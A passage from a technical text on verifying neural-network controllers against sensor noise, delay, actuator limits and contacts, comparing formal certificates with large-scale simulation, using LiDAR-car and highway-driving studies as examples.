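An error in the modelled forces acts like process noise, so a margin can absorb it if the error has a known bound. Suppose the true system in the running example is dx/dt = 1.1x + u. The model is then wrong by at most 0.08 on |x| ≤ 0.8. With sensor errors of up to 0.1, the total disturbance rises from 0.4 to 0.48 and the limit on the deviation rises from 0.32 to 0.39. Runs that start within 0.3 of zero still stay inside |x| ≤ 0.8. The quadrotor's margin is much smaller. If its thrust is 0.06 per cent stronger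 than the model predicts, the vertical acceleration at hover is wrong by about 0.0055, which uses up the whole margin.

Some errors in a sensor model are too large for any realistic margin. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified neural controllers for a small racing car that steers through hallways using LiDAR. Their model assumes that each laser ray returns the distance to the nearest wall. In a real hallway, a ray can bounce off a reflective surface, and the sensor then reports no obstacle. The verifier succeeded for seven of the 12 controllers tested on the car. Those seven avoided the walls in 64 of 70 runs with most reflective surfaces covered, but in only 47 of 70 with the surfaces uncovered. Two of them avoided the walls in only 0 and 2 of their ten uncovered runs. The other five controllers, which the verifier could not handle, did about as well in the covered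 hallway, with 45 safe runs out of 50, so these tests do not show that the verified controllers were safer.

A better sensor model can help in cases where a larger margin can't. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a noise model learned from real LiDAR scans and a filter that removes much of the noise. The researchers then verified that a car using this filter completes a right-hand turn under the learned noise.

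A constant bias in the sensor is easier to include. The worst-case bound already covers it if v̄ is at least as large as the bias, but a bound for independent errors needs an additional term. In the hour-long example, a bias of 0.02 raises the radius from 0.37 to about 0.44, which still fits for runs that start within 0.3 of zero. A bias of 0.1 would add at least 0.32, making the radius too large to fit.

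The worst-case bound also covers an attacker who can change each reading by at most v̄, but bounds for random errors do not. If an attacker makes every reading in the hour-long example 0.3 too low, the one-neuron loop settles at 0.40, outside the radius of 0.37. Each error is only three standard deviations, but the errors never cancel because they are all in the same direction. If an attacker can send any reading, no margin is enough, and the controller needs a second source of information.

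Delay makes the policy react to an old state. A reading that arrives T late is wrong by at most T times the state's highest speed. The one-neuron loop moves at up to 1.86 within |x| ≤ 0.8, so a delay of 0.01 acts like a sensor error of about 0.02 and on its own allows a deviation of about 0.06. Treating delay as sensor error works only for short delays. When the delay exceeds 0.34, the loop near zero develops growing oscillations, even with a perfect sensor.

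A limit on the commands can stop the loop from contracting, but it may still contract on a smaller region. If the actuator in the running example can produce a force of at most 2, the loop still contracts at a rate of 2 or more on |x| ≤ 0.54. Sensor errors of up to 0.1 can then cause a deviation of at most 0.2, so runs that start within 0.3 of zero stay within 0.5, inside the smaller region.

The limit can also be part of the policy from the start, as it was for Davydov's pendulum. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) clip the policy's output to the actuator's range, which does not increase its Lipschitz constant. They train this policy together with a Lyapunov function that must fall everywhere outside a small ball, for every disturbance up to a stated size. If a verifier confirms this, runs that start in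 a certain region never leave it and end up close to the target. An analyst can cover sensor noise by allowing disturbances of size ℓv̄ in every direction. The certificate limits the distance to the target, which is often what matters for safety, rather than the distance between two runs.

Contacts are the hardest case because they make the state jump. Suppose two nearly identical balls fall onto a hard floor at 3 metres per second and one lands slightly before the other. After the first bounces, it moves up while the second is still falling, so their velocities briefly differ by almost 6 metres per second. Starting the balls closer together shortens this period but does not reduce the difference. A contraction proof for the motion between contacts therefore cannot bound the velocity difference caused by the impact.

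Jumps at known times are more manageable. If each jump multiplies the gap by at most κ and jumps are at least T apart, the gap stays bounded as long as κe^(−cT) is below 1. The deviation just after a jump is then at most

(d/c) × κ(1 − e^(−cT))/(1 − κe^(−cT)).

In the running example, a jump that doubles the gap once per unit of time would raise the limit from 0.32 to 1.09, which is too large for the region. Tsukamoto and colleagues cite extensions of contraction theory to hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with jumps, and to certain kinds of delayed feedback. A certificate for a walking robot would need such results.

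### When no ordinary controller tolerates sensor errors

Sometimes the obstacle to a guarantee is the system itself, rather than the proof or the policy. In 1995, Randy Freeman constructed a system with two state variables that a smooth controller can bring to zero from any starting point if the sensors are perfect. But for every such controller that uses only the current reading, arbitrarily small sensor errors can drive the state to infinity.

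Sanfelice and Teel, in *On hybrid controllers that induce input-to-state stability with respect to measurement noise*, write the system in coordinates that make the reason visible. Rotating the state x about the origin by the angle −‖x‖² gives new coordinates η₁ and η₂, in which

dη₁/dt = −η₁, dη₂/dt = (η₁² + η₂²)η₂ + u.

With perfect sensors, the command u = −(η₁² + η₂² + 1)η₂ makes both coordinates decay at rate 1.

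A run that starts with η₁ = 0 keeps that value, so dη₂/dt = η₂³ + u. To bring such runs to zero, the command u must have the opposite sign from η₂. In the original coordinates, the states with η₁ = 0 form two spirals, one for each sign of η₂, that wind around each other. At distance r from the origin, the spirals are about π/(2r) apart, or 0.01 at a distance of 157. A sensor error of that size can make a state on one spiral look like a state on the other. The command then has the wrong sign, so |η₂| grows at a rate above |η₂|³ and the state reaches infinity in finite time.

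This loop contracts at rate 1 if we measure distance in the new coordinates, so a good contraction rate does not rule out the problem. The rotation distorts distances more as the state gets further from the origin, and neither the metric condition number nor L_π has an upper limit over the whole plane. The deviation bound is therefore infinite, which is correct here.

Sanfelice and Teel point out that if the system and controller are continuous, runs from any bounded set of starting states stay bounded as long as the sensor errors are small enough. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* explains that a Lyapunov function still decreases under small errors because they change a continuous controller's command only slightly. Tanh and ReLU networks are continuous, so Freeman's result doesn't rule out a certificate for them on a bounded region. But continuity alone doesn't determine how large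 an error the loop can tolerate, so the analyst still has to calculate it.

A policy that chooses among a few fixed actions is not continuous. Sontag describes a controller that moves a state around a circle towards a target at the bottom, clockwise from the right half and anticlockwise from the left. If the state is just left of the top but the sensor places it on the right, the controller moves it back towards the top. Repeated errors like this can keep it near the top. One remedy is to hold each decision for a minimum time, so that the state moves away from the switching point before the controller decides again.

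Sontag also states that a controller can tolerate small sensor errors without such a minimum time exactly when the system has a continuously differentiable control-Lyapunov function. Some available command can make this function decrease at every state except the target. Actuator errors are easier to handle. Malisoff, Rifford and Sontag (2004), in *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input-to-State Stabilization*, design controllers that limit the effect of actuator errors of any bounded size, but they guarantee tolerance only of small sensor errors.

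Later work shows that controllers can do more if they vary with time or have memory. *Input-to-state stability with respect to measurement disturbances for one-dimensional systems* (Chung Siong Fah, 1999) considers systems with one state in which the command enters linearly. If a continuous controller stabilises such a system with perfect sensors, a controller that varies periodically with time can also limit the effect of sensor errors of any bounded size. Counterexamples show that one that doesn't vary with time is not always enough.

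For Freeman's system, Sanfelice and Teel use a controller with memory that needs only the measured distance from the origin, not the angle. The size of its command grows with this distance, and the command reverses sign if the distance has doubled since the last reversal. The state then stays within a distance that depends on its starting point and the size of the noise, plus a small margin that the designer can choose. *Data-driven input-to-state stabilization with respect to measurement errors* (2023) extends the design problem to polynomial systems with unknown equations and gives conditions under which noisy recorded data can be used to design a controller that limits the effect of sensor errors.

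### A small deviation from a bad run

Even if the noisy run stays close to the noise-free run, the noise-free run may be unsafe or fail at the task. If we replace the one-neuron policy with −4 tanh(y − 1), the loop comes to rest at x = 1.35 and contracts there at a rate of about 2.5. If the task is to keep the state near zero, this policy fails even with perfect sensors, and the certificate only guarantees that the state will stay close to that failing run when the sensors are slightly noisy.

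The same can happen with a trained policy. Prebet and colleagues trained a network to drive the highway car in a simulator where the car in front rarely braked hard. In tests where the front car did brake hard, the network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. The network had not learned to brake in time, so more accurate sensors would not have helped. A claim of safety therefore needs separate evidence that the noise-free run stays far enough from danger, and a claim of success needs evidence that that run completes the task.

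### Proof or large-scale simulation

Prebet and colleagues then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in a simulator where other cars often braked suddenly. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking front car, which supports a crash rate below 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, for starting states chosen the same way. Their verifier, which covers every starting state the specification allows, still found 11,059 regions of inputs in which the network could choose an unsafe action. Simulations from one representative input per region produced 8,713 crashes with a braking front car and 4,852 in the default simulator.

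The two results are compatible because the random test runs rarely or never started in the dangerous regions. The main argument for a certificate, even one with loose bounds, is that it covers states nobody thought to test. A successful proof would also have covered trips of any length, while simulations cover only trips of finite length.

Simulators also introduce errors. In 181 of the cases in the default simulator, and 40 in the one with a braking front car, the simulator showed a crash even if the network's car braked fully, although the proof rules out such a crash. These false crashes disappeared with a finer time step, while almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

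Certificates are also useful for failures too rare to measure practically by simulation. For the one-neuron controller with Gaussian errors, the probability of leaving |x| ≤ 0.8 within an hour is below 10⁻¹¹. To show this with 95 per cent confidence by simulation, an engineer would need about 3 × 10¹¹ hour-long runs without a failure, or 34 million years of simulated operation, whereas the certificate takes a few lines of arithmetic. But such a small probability is meaningful only if the assumptions behind it are at least as reliable. If one sensor in a thousand has a fault that the noise model leaves out, that fault will cause far more failures than the Gaussian errors.

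Simulation is better when a proof is impossible or too loose to use. A simulator can include contacts, delays, saturated motors, camera images and networks of any size, and it measures the deviation directly instead of adding up worst cases. The quadrotor audit can't cover position errors of 5 centimetres, but an engineer can simulate thousands of flights with errors that large and measure how far the quadrotor strays. If the flights are independent, 3,000 without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. For many robots this is more useful than a proof that covers errors of only a millimetre. The result applies only to the noise, starting states and surroundings that the simulator generates, and n runs can't support claims about failures much rarer than one in n.

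The bound that D'Silva and Tsukamoto calibrate with simulated runs falls between the two. Their method can give more weight to runs that resemble the intended use, but it still needs about a thousand runs to support a failure probability of 0.001.

An engineer can also combine proof and simulation, as Prebet and colleagues did when they used the verifier's counterexamples as starting states. They also turned the proof's safety condition into a monitor that checks each action while the car drives and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. When they added the monitor to the first network, the crash rate with a braking front car fell from 99.6 per cent to zero in 1,000 runs, and the average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. A monitor can thus make a policy usable even if the policy fails verification. But the monitor depends on the same sensors as the policy, so on a real car its safety condition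 would need a margin for errors in the measured distances and speeds.
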